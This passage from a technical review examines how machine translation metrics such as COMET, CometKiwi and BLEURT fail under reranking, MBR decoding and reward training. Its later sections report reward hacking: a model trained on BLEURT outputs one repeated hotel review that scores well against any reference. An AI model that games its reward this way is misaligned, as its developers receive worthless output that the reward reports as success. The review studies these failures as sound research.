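| Russian | 0.853 | 0.797 (Ukrainian), 0.536 (Chinese) | 0.463 |
| Ukrainian | 0.832 | 0.807 (Russian), 0.540 (Chinese) | 0.472 |
| Chinese | 0.862 | 0.655 (Russian), 0.644 (Ukrainian) | 0.435 |

When a user asks for Ukrainian and gets Russian, the translation has failed, but the score falls by only 0.025, not much more than the 0.017 threshold given earlier for a difference that raters would notice. Even a translation into Chinese instead of Russian scored higher than an unrelated Russian sentence.

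Zouhar and colleagues left CometKiwi out of this test because it uses no reference, so nothing in its input shows which language the user wanted. Knowles and colleagues also found that text in the wrong language is a particular problem for metrics without references. Developers can screen for such text with language identification software. A later section describes what happened in training runs without this screening.

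### Copying the source

A QE metric compares the output with the source, so it might give a very high score to an untranslated copy of the source, which has exactly the right meaning and is perfectly fluent. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) tested this on CometKiwi-XL in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. For each paragraph, they scored the reference translation, the source text, mixtures in which the first part came from the source and the rest from the reference, and the reference with its first part cut off.

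| Share of the reference replaced or cut | Source text in its place | Nothing in its place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| First 25% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First 50% | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| First 75% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| All | 0.23 | not tested |

A copy of the source scored 0.23, less than half the reference's score, and the score fell steadily as the copied share grew. Copying a passage scored no higher than leaving it out, so the general claim that QE metrics reward copying is wrong for this metric.

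The result may not hold for metrics that are trained on other data or that encode the source and output separately. CometKiwi processes the two as one sequence, so it can detect that they are identical, and its training data may well have included copied output that raters had marked down. Kocmi and colleagues also measured the correlation between copying and scores in the real output of the competing systems. It was negative for CometKiwi-XL and positive for xCOMET-XL, though the positive correlation was close to zero, at 0.061. Some metrics appeared to reward copying in some individual paragraphs but not in others.

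The experiment copied large blocks of text, at least a quarter of a paragraph, so it gives little evidence about a model that leaves one difficult term in English. Sometimes that is the correct translation, as with many product names, so a metric can't learn to penalize every copied word. The experiment also doesn't cover fluent output in a third language, which doesn't repeat the source's wording. Kocmi and colleagues describe this as a common pitfall of QE metrics, so they named the target language in the prompt of the language-model judge they used alongside CometKiwi-XL.

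### Omissions, additions and hallucinations

The cut references also serve as a test for omissions. CometKiwi-XL's score fell by 0.09 when the first quarter of the translation was missing and by 0.10 when the last quarter was. Omissions that large are easy to notice, but those in the XQ-MEval data were much smaller. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to delete one word or phrase that carried important information, and never a whole clause. For additions, it had to insert information that the selected passage did not contain. The moderate agreement reported earlier for COMET and CometKiwi on single translations in these data covers four kinds of error together, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from omissions.

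The largest collection of planted errors is ACES, from 2022, which covers 68 kinds of error. According to *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025), each item has a source sentence, a good translation, an incorrect one, a reference and a label for the error. A metric passes if it scores the good translation higher, whether by 0.001 or by 0.3. Ignoring the size of the gap is less of a defect than it seems for GRPO, which rescales the differences within each group anyway.

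Planted errors may be easier or harder to detect than those models make. HalOmi avoids this problem by using human annotations of hallucinations and omissions in 18 translation directions, as *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) notes. *M²PO* (2025), a paper on preference training for translation, plots CometKiwi-XXL and xCOMET scores against HalOmi's human ratings of how much of the source each translation covers. It labels coverage between 30 and 80, where partial errors are common, a "Zone of Uncertainty". As in the other results, the metrics seem better at distinguishing a complete translation from one unrelated to the source than at scoring a translation that omits a phrase.

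*Omnilingual MT* (2026), a report on translation for 1,600 languages, compares metric scores with human annotations case by case. The scores mostly matched the annotations for obvious hallucinations and for translations with the opposite meaning, so a real metric may be more likely to detect a dropped negation than the invented train example suggests. They differed over register, coherence across a paragraph and which words in a sentence mattered most.

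### Paraphrase and literal wording

The tests so far damaged the translation, but a metric can also fail by changing its score when the quality stays the same. Translators and translation systems tend to follow the source's wording closely, which produces a style called translationese. *Omnilingual MT* found that metrics tend to give literal translations higher scores than people think they deserve.

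Zouhar and colleagues first replaced the ordinary English-to-German references from 2019 with versions that people had paraphrased as freely as possible. COMET-22 scores fell sharply, although the translations had not changed. The ranking of the systems hardly moved (Kendall's τ was 0.98), so someone comparing systems could ignore the drop. The sensitivity is more concerning when COMET-22 is used as a reward, because it could favour outputs that share the style of the references.

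They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the output of the ten best systems. This changed CometKiwi's ranking of the systems more than COMET-22's, but nobody checked whether the paraphrases were as good as the originals. GPT-4o may have introduced errors into some systems' output, in which case the ranking should have changed.

### Length

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, tested whether QE metrics mark down a translation just for being long. They used professionally corrected translations from English into ten languages, which they treated as error-free. They scored the first segment of each document alone, then the first two together, and so on up to five.

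All six metrics scored the five-segment passages lower than the single segments in all ten languages. On a scale from 0 to 100, the drop was 4.0 to 8.0 points for MetricX-24, 1.5 to 5.6 for CometKiwi, and 1.7 to 13.5 for judges built by prompting or fine-tuning a language model. A minor MQM error is worth 4 points on this scale. Zhang and colleagues argue that the drops are too large to come from small flaws that the correctors missed. Their argument is convincing for the judges with the largest drops but less so for CometKiwi, whose drop could in most cases come from about one missed minor error.

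Like the bias between languages described earlier, a penalty that grows with the source text does more harm in data filtering than in GRPO.

The experiment more relevant to rewards kept the source fixed. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write several versions of each translation, then paired a shorter version with a longer one. Two professionals compared the versions without being told which was meant to be shorter, and the researchers kept only the 1,759 pairs that both judged equally good. An unbiased metric should score the shorter version higher half the time.

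| Metric | Shorter preferred, from English | Shorter preferred, into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 40.6% | 42.2% |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, only two learned metrics clearly favour shorter translations, MetricX-24 out of English and CometKiwi into English. This is narrower than their conclusion that learned metrics generally do so. With about 900 pairs in each direction, chance alone can move a result about 3 points from 50%, and the other figures for learned metrics are within that range or at its edge. CometKiwi's preference was strongest from Japanese, where it chose the shorter version 76% of the time. Gemini clearly prefers longer translations in both directions, so replacing a learned metric with a language model may only reverse the bias.

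Zhang and colleagues traced MetricX-24's penalty on long passages to its training data, in which long translations without errors are rare, so the model had learned that long texts contain errors. Larger versions of MetricX-24 were no less biased in the test with matched pairs. Retraining the metric to predict errors per unit of length reduced the penalty on passages of more than three segments, and its agreement with human raters stayed within 1.5 points of the original's.

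### Gender

Many languages require a translator to choose a masculine or feminine form where English has only one. If the English sentence doesn't reveal the person's gender, both forms are correct and should score the same. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 QE metrics on professional translations that differed only in the words marked for gender. Its main dataset covers eight target languages.

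Most metrics scored the masculine version significantly higher than the feminine one, though the differences were small. For Mistral 7B, which was among the metrics closest to parity, the feminine version averaged 99.6% of the masculine score. MetricX-23 came closest to treating the two equally. In the CometKiwi family, the preference for masculine forms grew with model size. In a separate test in Italian, Spanish and German, most metrics also scored gender-neutral wording below gendered wording, although the neutral version is arguably the most faithful when the source leaves gender open.

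Zaranis and colleagues then used sentences in which only one form is correct, because the English contains a cue such as "her". They counted an error when the metric did not score the correct form higher. In a harder version, the cue appeared only in the preceding sentence, and they added that sentence and a machine translation of it to the metric's input. The ratios in the table compare the error rate for women with the error rate for men.

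| Metric | Errors, cue in the sentence | Ratio, women to men | Errors, cue in the preceding sentence | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi (2022) | 11% | 1.70 | 19% | 6.68 |
| CometKiwi XXL | 7% | 0.87 | 14% | 4.85 |
| xCOMET-XL | 10% | 1.81 | 24% | 7.03 |
| MetricX-23 XL | 12% | 1.19 | 28% | 1.60 |

One example describes the Ukrainian politician Yulia Tymoshenko as an academic. xCOMET-XL scored the masculine Italian noun higher than the feminine one, with or without the preceding sentence that made the gender clear. The very high ratios in the last column need some caution because these metrics were built to score single sentences, and the machine translation of the added sentence may have been biased towards masculine forms.

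### Which blind spots training can reach

Planting an error in a translation can show that a metric has a blind spot, but not whether a model trained on that metric will exploit it. That depends on whether the model produces translations with such errors, and on which other outputs they are compared with when it does.

When a metric is used as a training reward, a small, consistent bias may do more harm than a large error such as the 0.537 that CometKiwi gave an empty line for German to English. Suppose a model generates eight translations of a sentence, seven ordinary ones that score 0.80 and an empty one that scores 0.537. Under GRPO the empty one gets an advantage of about −2.6, so training makes it rarer. Now suppose all eight are equally good, but four use a masculine form and score 0.805 while four use a feminine form and score 0.800. The masculine versions each get an advantage of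 +1 and the feminine ones −1. Other differences within real groups dilute this effect, but a small bias that always points the same way can accumulate over thousands of updates. Zaranis and colleagues found that gender bias carries over even when a metric is only used to select translations. Feminine versions failed quality cutoffs more often than equally valid masculine ones, and reranking with a QE metric made the translations better overall but more biased.

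Some other flaws in the metrics would be hard for a translation model to exploit. Zouhar and colleagues trained a version of COMET on translations that each began with the year of the WMT data they came from. Human ratings had been higher in 2021 than in 2019, and the metric learned this difference. It gave the same test translations an average score of 0.737 with "2019" in front and 0.749 with "2021". A translation model could exploit this only if it sometimes began its output with a year, and nothing in ordinary training would lead it to do that.

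Even a metric that passes these tests may be unsafe to use as a reward, because researchers can plant only the errors they think of, and a model trained on the metric may learn to make others. When one team used ACES to build a test for hallucinations in English, French and German, it found no suitable examples of wrong tense or negation and had to write its own.

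## What happens when a metric picks the best of many translations

Reranking and MBR decoding can expose errors that nobody thought to plant. Both leave the model's weights fixed, so they also show the effects of optimising for a metric before any training.

### Why the winner's score is too high

A metric's score depends partly on the translation's quality and partly on the metric's error. The candidate with the highest score is therefore likely to be good, but its score is also likely to be too high.

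The size of this effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a model generates 20 translations and the metric gives each one a score

s = q + e

where q is its true quality and e is the metric's error. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are independent. Their variances add up, so s has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414.

The largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution is on average 1.868, according to the formula for n draws, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). The scores have a standard deviation of 1.414, so the winner's expected score is 1.868 × 1.414 = 2.64. Because quality and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any given score, so the winner's expected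 quality and expected error are both 1.32.

A candidate picked at random has an expected quality of 0, so the selection did improve quality, but the score rose by twice as much. An error-free metric would have picked a translation with an expected quality of 1.87.

Statisticians call the overstatement the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that it follows the same equation that breeders use to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit. With other standard deviations, the winner's expected quality is

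κₙ × σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

where κₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, and σ_q and σ_e are the standard deviations of quality and error. This has an awkward consequence for strong translation models, whose candidates may all be about equally good. If σ_q is only 0.2 and σ_e is still 1, the best of 20 has an expected score of 1.90 and an expected quality of 0.07.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept the rewrite with the best test score. With 16 test questions, the winner's true advantage over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. They could reduce the error by adding test questions, but a developer who reranks translations can't reduce it by scoring them again, because a learned metric gives the same translation the same score every time.

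### When more candidates stop helping

The calculation assumes that the candidates are independent draws, that quality and error are both normally distributed, and that the error doesn't depend on quality. The equal split also requires quality and error to have the same standard deviation. An error common to all the candidates is harmless because it doesn't change which one is chosen.

Under these assumptions, more candidates always help, though with diminishing returns. The winner's expected quality is 1.32 with 20 candidates, 1.77 with 100 and 2.30 with 1,024. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes other kinds of error, assuming that true quality has an upper and a lower limit.

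| Distribution of the metric's error | Winner's quality as candidates are added |
|---|---|
| Normal | keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Laplace (large errors more common) | rises, then levels off |
| Heavy-tailed (very large errors more common still) | eventually returns to that of a random candidate |
| Normal, but most variable for bad translations | can fall below that of a random candidate |

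When a metric's errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality. This case matters most for translation, because the tests with planted errors showed that metrics can score very poor translations erratically. If the scores of bad translations vary widely, a large enough set of candidates will contain a bad one with an excellent score.

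The usual measures of agreement with human raters can miss this problem. When a metric picks from 64 candidates, about half the time the winner is in the top 1% of the model's outputs by the metric's ranking. The agreement measures average over all outputs, so errors confined to that 1% hardly affect them. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, adding candidates eventually made the choice worse even though the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

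They also examined learned reward models on public sets of answers to maths, science, coding and instruction-following problems. Failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. They did not test translation metrics, so it is unclear which row of the table applies to COMET or CometKiwi.

### Wrong numbers and names

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) looked for flaws in COMET by using it to select translations. They trained two small translation models, one from German to English and one from English to German, and sampled 100 translations of each of about 1,000 news sentences. They then compared the translations that MBR decoding selected using COMET with those it selected using lexical metrics.

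Some of the translations COMET chose had wrong numbers or misspelled names. In one sentence about a musician who left a band in 1970, it chose a translation that gave the year as 1980. In another, it chose one that spelled President Tebboune's name "Tebboene". Most of the other candidates had the correct number or name.

To measure this, they used F1 scores to compare the numbers in each translation with those in the source, and the personal names with those in a reference translation. Beam search, in the first row of the table, is an ordinary decoding method that looks for the translation to which the model assigns the highest probability.

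| How the translation was chosen | Numbers, into English | Numbers, into German | Names, into English | Names, into German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET, 2020 version (DA) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET, 2021 version (MQM) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
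| MBR with the 2020 version, retrained | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

Amrhein and Sennrich checked the flagged numbers by hand because some mismatches are harmless, such as "15:00" for "3 pm". Real errors made up 4.4% of numbers in translations picked with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version.

MBR itself accounts for part of the 2021 version's poor result, because it compares each candidate with other samples, which also contain mistakes. Choosing the sample closest to two human translations instead raised this version's F1 for numbers from 82.4 to 91.4 into English and from 77.1 to 86.0 into German. The 2020 version's F1 hardly changed.

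They then altered reference translations and measured how much COMET's score fell. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average, changing a name by 0.068, and changing an ordinary noun by 0.232. Replacing the whole translation with an unrelated sentence lowered it by 1.3 to 1.6. When human translations were used as the references, each type of small change lowered the score more, but the order was the same.

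These results can be reconciled with WMT's 2021 test, in which COMET mostly scored a correct translation above a copy with swapped numbers. The two translations in such a test are otherwise the same, so even a tiny penalty for the error decides which scores higher. Among 100 samples that differ in many ways, a translation with a wrong year can still score highest because of a slightly better choice of noun. A planted-error test that checks only which version scores higher will therefore miss this weakness.

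Amrhein and Sennrich tried to fix this by training COMET on such errors. They added translations with damaged numbers or names to the original training data, about 61,000 to about 640,000, and gave each one the original human rating minus a penalty. With the largest penalty, changing a number lowered the score by 0.393, ten times as much as before retraining and more than changing a noun. MBR with the retrained metric made fewer mistakes, but in every column of the table it still did worse than MBR with the better of the two lexical metrics. Raising the share of damaged examples further didn't help.

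Retraining changed COMET's average correlation with human ratings of whole systems by only 0.006. A developer who checked only these correlations would not have discovered the weakness or learned that retraining had reduced it. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the pretrained encoder gives different numbers very similar vectors, which later training can't easily undo. They studied one language pair and versions of COMET older than COMET-22, so the error rates may not apply to current metrics. They also saw a few reversed meanings and nonsensical German compounds among the translations COMET chose, but did not count them.

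### Metric interference

Once a metric has chosen a translation, its score for that translation is no longer independent evidence of quality. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference, or MINT. The term also covers evaluation with a metric related to the one that helped build the system. They used Tower-v2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, to generate 20 candidates for each segment of the 2023 WMT test set, and compared MBR decoding with greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable token at each step. The results below are for English to Chinese, where the effect was strongest. Lower MetricX scores are better.

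| How the translation was chosen | chrF | COMET-22 | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX-23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

Choosing by COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. Choosing by chrF from the same 20 candidates kept chrF at 43.45, so the candidates themselves don't explain the fall. CometKiwi and MetricX scores also improved, while BLEURT scores declined slightly.

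In the other three language pairs, all between English and German or Chinese, scores on every learned metric improved when COMET or BLEURT picked the translation, and picking with COMET lowered chrF by only about 1 point. Choosing from more candidates did not make the disagreement between metrics worse. With 50 candidates for English to Chinese, COMET rose to 88.72, while chrF was 40.35, slightly higher than with 20.

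COMET and chrF agreed for about 63% of English-to-Chinese segments on whether MBR had improved the translation or made it worse. They disagreed on about 33%, and these segments caused the disagreement between these averages. Some disagreement is normal. When Pombal and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter version, using greedy decoding for both, the two metrics agreed on more than 70% of segments. But under MBR, the disagreements shifted heavily towards segments where COMET rose and chrF fell. A segment whose chrF had not changed could be expected to gain almost 2 COMET points.

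Evaluating with a second metric helps only if its errors differ from those of the metric used for selection. COMET and BLEURT scores correlate at 0.75 on single segments, and selecting with BLEURT also distorted COMET's scores relative to chrF, though less than selecting with COMET did. COMET's average fell slightly under BLEURT selection, so the average doesn't reveal this distortion. Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion between COMET and human scores in WMT 2024 data.

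Data filtering had milder effects. The small language model Gemma-2B was trained on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen at random or by CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. For English to Chinese, each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection, but most metrics agreed that filtering had helped. CometKiwi's selection improved scores on every metric in all four language pairs, including lexical metrics such as chrF, which rose from 24.36 to 26.57 for English to Chinese.

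Elsewhere, metrics favour their own selections less than Pombal and colleagues' summary suggests. For German to English and Chinese to English, the model trained on CometKiwi's selection scored best on all nine metrics, including xCOMET and MetricX. For English to German, however, training on xCOMET's selection instead of a random one lowered chrF sharply, from 50.75 to 39.61, and COMET from 69.34 to 65.46, while xCOMET's own score rose.

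### Does a lower chrF mean a worse translation?

One objection to these results is that chrF, like other lexical metrics, penalizes legitimate paraphrase. If selecting by COMET favors freer translations that are just as accurate, chrF will fall even though the translations are no worse. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and leave open how much of the disagreement is real. Earlier work gives the objection some support. Amrhein and Sennrich note that people had preferred translations chosen by MBR with BLEURT to beam search output when the translation model was strong enough.

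*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from human raters. The team generated up to 1,024 translations of each segment with Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and used the 2022 CometKiwi to select the best one. For English to Japanese, four bilingual annotators rated 50 segments per model size with ESA.

| Model size (parameters) | Single translation | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
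|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

Selection improved the human ratings at every model size, and the best of 1,024 candidates from the largest model scored 73.5, slightly above the human reference. The gains were smallest for the two largest models, which the selection formula would predict if their candidates vary less in quality. With only 50 segments, differences of a point or two mean little. Tan and colleagues conclude that small models with 1,024 candidates consistently beat larger models with one, but the 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.2 with 1,024 candidates, below the 32-billion-parameter model's 67.1 with one.

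BLEU and chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words) improved much less, so they greatly understated the benefit that the raters saw. Averaged over the language pairs with plentiful data, they peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly. But this doesn't settle the dispute about the Chinese results, because chrF++ never fell far. In English to Chinese, it was at least as high with 1,024 candidates as with one for every model size Tan and colleagues list. The ratings also cover only the two extremes, so quality might have peaked somewhere between them.

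In the same study, a fall in chrF++ did reveal a failure in English to Icelandic translation. As candidates were added, chrF++ dropped substantially for every model except the largest, while the learned metrics kept rising. The models wrote poor Icelandic and sometimes switched to Chinese. For a sentence about prison oversight, the translation chosen from 256 candidates was garbled Icelandic with a passage of Chinese, and CometKiwi scored it at 0.41. The translation chosen from 1,024 was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80.

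This resembles the case where errors vary most for bad translations. Output that the model produces once in a thousand attempts rarely affects a choice among four candidates, but it can easily decide a choice among 1,024. A developer who tested reranking with only a few candidates could miss the problem.

A fall in chrF is therefore a reason to inspect the output, but not proof of damage. Some errors, such as a wrong year or an Icelandic translation written in Chinese, are failures however freely one translates, and simple software can flag many of them. Amrhein and Sennrich checked numbers by hand, which answers the paraphrase objection for that kind of error. For the English-to-Chinese drop of 3.48 points, only human ratings of the two sets of translations could show how much quality was lost, if any.

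### Choosing with several metrics

Combining several metrics whose errors differ can reduce the effect of any one metric's errors on the selection. In the example with 20 candidates, selecting with a single metric gives a translation with an expected quality of 1.32. Averaging four equally good metrics with independent errors cuts the variance of the error to a quarter and raises the expected quality to 1.67. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the expected quality is only 1.46. Adding more metrics of this kind can't raise it above 1.52, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

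Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested this remedy with human raters. They selected translations by MBR decoding, using either a single metric or an ensemble, and compared automatic scores with human ratings. Learned metrics overestimated the quality of translations selected with the same metric. They also overestimated those selected with other learned metrics, which fits Pombal and colleagues' finding that related metrics are not a safe check. The human raters judged translations selected with an ensemble to be better than those selected with a single metric.

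This result is stronger evidence than a better score on another automatic metric would be. But only one person rated each translation, so the ratings of individual segments are noisy. An ensemble also makes the result harder to evaluate, because it leaves fewer unrelated metrics to use.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

Pombal and colleagues tried to repair the evaluation instead of the selection. Their method, MintAdjust, estimates what the interfering metric would have scored a translation if it had not helped to choose it. For COMET, it works as follows:

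1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET for selection, and score them with COMET and with several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model to predict the COMET score from the other scores. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
3. Score the translations that COMET did choose with the other metrics, and use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

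Suppose COMET gives a chosen translation 0.90, but translations with similar scores from other metrics usually get 0.87 from COMET. MintAdjust uses 0.87 instead. The method needs no human ratings, but the other metrics' scores must be less inflated than COMET's.

They tested the method on a Tower-v2 system from WMT 2024 that used MBR with COMET. Automatic metrics ranked this system first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not. The table shows agreement with the human ratings when this system is compared with others. The strong systems are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

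| Evaluation method | SPA, all systems | SPA, strong systems | Segment accuracy, strong systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 | 0.446 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.822 | 0.652 | 0.439 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 | 0.451 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 | 0.455 |

MintAdjust has the best figures, but its gains against strong systems are small, and over all systems it is no better than uncorrected COMET to three decimal places. The results also varied by language: for English to Ukrainian, the correction lowered SPA from 0.81 to 0.72. Developers often switch to MetricX or xCOMET to avoid interference, but this gave lower system-level agreement than keeping COMET.

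A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems did better, with an SPA of 0.866 over all systems. But Pombal and colleagues found this combination by comparing variants on the same test data, so its advantage might be smaller on a new test. The method also requires the evaluator to know which metric interfered and to have output from systems which that metric did not influence. Such output may be hard to find when developers have already used metrics to filter their training data.

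## What happens when a model is trained on a reference-based metric

Unlike reranking and MBR decoding, training can make a model produce outputs that it would almost never have produced before. A reference should limit this by requiring high-scoring outputs to resemble a human translation of the same sentence. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on six metrics. The reference did limit the model's outputs with some metrics, though with drawbacks, and completely failed to do so with others.

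### One model, six rewards

Yan and colleagues first trained small models on parallel text to translate between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. They then fine-tuned each model by minimum risk training, with one metric at a time as the reward. They used beam search to generate 12 candidate translations for each source sentence. They tracked the other metrics throughout and kept the version of each model that scored highest on the reward, as a developer who trusted the reward would do.

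Three of the metrics were trained on human ratings: BLEURT, a 2020 version of COMET, and UniTE. UniTE is built on the same encoder as COMET and can take the reference with or without the source. BLEU, BERTScore and BARTScore were not trained on human ratings. BARTScore rates a text by the probability that the language model BART gives it. The table shows the percentage change in each score for English to German. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score turned negative.

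| Reward | BLEU | BERTScore | BARTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE (reference only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BERTScore | +0.7 | +0.7 | −0.2 | +0.7 | +4.6 | +4.3 |
| BARTScore | −100.0 | −176.8 | +92.2 | −79.8 | −574.4 | −397.1 |
| BLEURT | −100.0 | −107.5 | −20.3 | +15.0 | −435.0 | −423.1 |
| COMET | −14.8 | −3.0 | −0.9 | +1.7 | +13.4 | +10.9 |
| UniTE (reference only) | −31.7 | −11.5 | −3.1 | −0.4 | +2.7 | +19.1 |
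| UniTE (source and reference) | −39.1 | −15.3 | −4.2 | −2.4 | −4.3 | +22.0 |

Training on BLEU had no effect, probably because Yan and colleagues had already chosen the starting model for its BLEU score. Training on COMET raised COMET by 13% and lowered BLEU by 15%, from 28.4 to about 24.2. They suggest the model was learning to match the reference's meaning in different words. BLEURT also rose slightly in the same run. This gives their explanation some support because BLEURT has a different encoder, but no human raters compared the translations.

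### The hotel review

Training on BLEURT raised BLEURT by 15% and reduced BLEU to zero. The model produced the same German text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. That text praises a hotel's location and obliging staff twice, and it contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "help-helpful"). A version that differs by one capital letter appeared another 386 times, so the two texts account for more than a third of the test set.

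Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation, because it scores well against any reference. They scored the hotel review against three references that have nothing to do with it:

| Reference | BLEURT score of the hotel review |
|---|---|
| 123 | 0.869 |
| a | 0.897 |
| May the sunshine always be with you. | 0.834 |

For comparison, real translations by the baseline English-to-German model in Ramos and colleagues' study, discussed below, averaged 0.759 on BLEURT. The hotel review therefore scores higher than an ordinary translation of nearly any text.

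A text like the hotel review could come to dominate a model's output because it scores highly whatever the source is. Many more updates therefore reinforce it than reinforce a good translation of one sentence, which scores highly only when that sentence comes up in training. Once all 12 candidates are variants of the same text, their scores hardly differ, and the reward no longer pushes the model back towards translating.

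BARTScore also had universal translations. The German-to-English model trained on it repeated "Mallorca!" over and over, and one such string appeared 141 times. For translation out of English, Yan and colleagues computed BARTScore from only the source and the output, so the German row in the table above is for a reward that used no reference. The German-to-English reward did use references, and BLEU still fell by 99.7%.

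### Which directions collapsed

BLEURT did not fail in every translation direction. The next table compares it with COMET in all six. The changes are again percentages, and the steps are the number of training updates before the reward peaked.

| Direction | BLEURT reward: steps | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET reward: steps | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 5,750 | +15.0 | −100.0 | 550 | +13.4 | −14.8 |
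| English to Chinese | 3,500 | +29.0 | −96.8 | 500 | +7.0 | −5.9 |
| English to Finnish | 1,400 | +2.2 | −51.2 | 800 | +2.0 | −12.2 |
| German to English | 100 | +0.4 | −1.3 | 450 | +7.4 | −5.1 |
| Chinese to English | 550 | +1.7 | −7.1 | 550 | +16.5 | −7.1 |
| Finnish to English | 250 | +0.3 | −3.7 | 300 | +1.5 | −2.6 |

Training on BLEURT was about as harmless as training on COMET for translation into English, and COMET scores rose along with BLEURT scores in all three of those directions. But BLEURT training ruined the models translating from English into German and Chinese, and halved the BLEU score of the one translating into Finnish. BLEURT began as a metric for English text, so the multilingual version may judge other languages less reliably, but the experiment didn't test this.

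The long training times in the table are partly a result of the collapse rather than its cause. Yan and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest reward. For translation into German, the BLEURT score kept rising long after the translations had become useless, so its peak came late. For translation from German, it stopped rising after 100 steps. The two models that had stopped translating had the largest gains in BLEURT, 15% and 29%, so a developer watching only the reward would have considered them the most successful BLEURT runs.

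### Two suggested causes

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the training data. The English–German corpus contains many nearly identical reviews saying that the room was clean and comfortable and the staff friendly. A model trained on so many of them can easily generate another, even for an unrelated source, and this review can then appear among the candidates. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT's training has a related bias, because its rated and artificial examples come from similar corpora.

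The first half of this explanation is convincing because it accounts for the subject of the text, but it doesn't explain why BLEURT gives 0.87 to a hotel review when the reference is "123". That part remains a conjecture, because neither the model nor the metric was retrained without the reviews. The search for the reviews also covered only the English–German data, but the Chinese model, trained on a different corpus, collapsed too.

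Yan and colleagues attribute BARTScore's failure to the fact that it rewards text a language model finds probable, which includes repetition. UvA-MT also rewards such text. Yan and colleagues also tried a variant of BARTScore that measures how probable the reference is given the output. Training on this variant produced universal suffixes, which are strings that the model could add to a correct translation without lowering its score.

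COMET uses the source and BLEURT does not, but the UniTE results suggest that this difference is not what protected COMET from universal translations. Training on UniTE with only the reference produced no universal translation, and adding the source slightly increased the loss of BLEU in German, from 32% to 39%.

### Metrics with the same encoder

COMET and UniTE, both built on XLM-RoBERTa, rose and fell together during training, and so did BLEURT and BERTScore, both based on BERT. For translation into English, these two pairs had the strongest correlations. For translation out of English, BLEURT's collapse lowered its correlation with BERTScore, though only to 0.82. Yan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the encoder, but COMET and UniTE were also both trained on human ratings, so the encoder may not be the whole reason. Whatever the reason, a gain in UniTE only weakly confirms a gain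 in COMET. For example, when the COMET-trained German model lost 15% of its BLEU score, its UniTE score rose by 11%.

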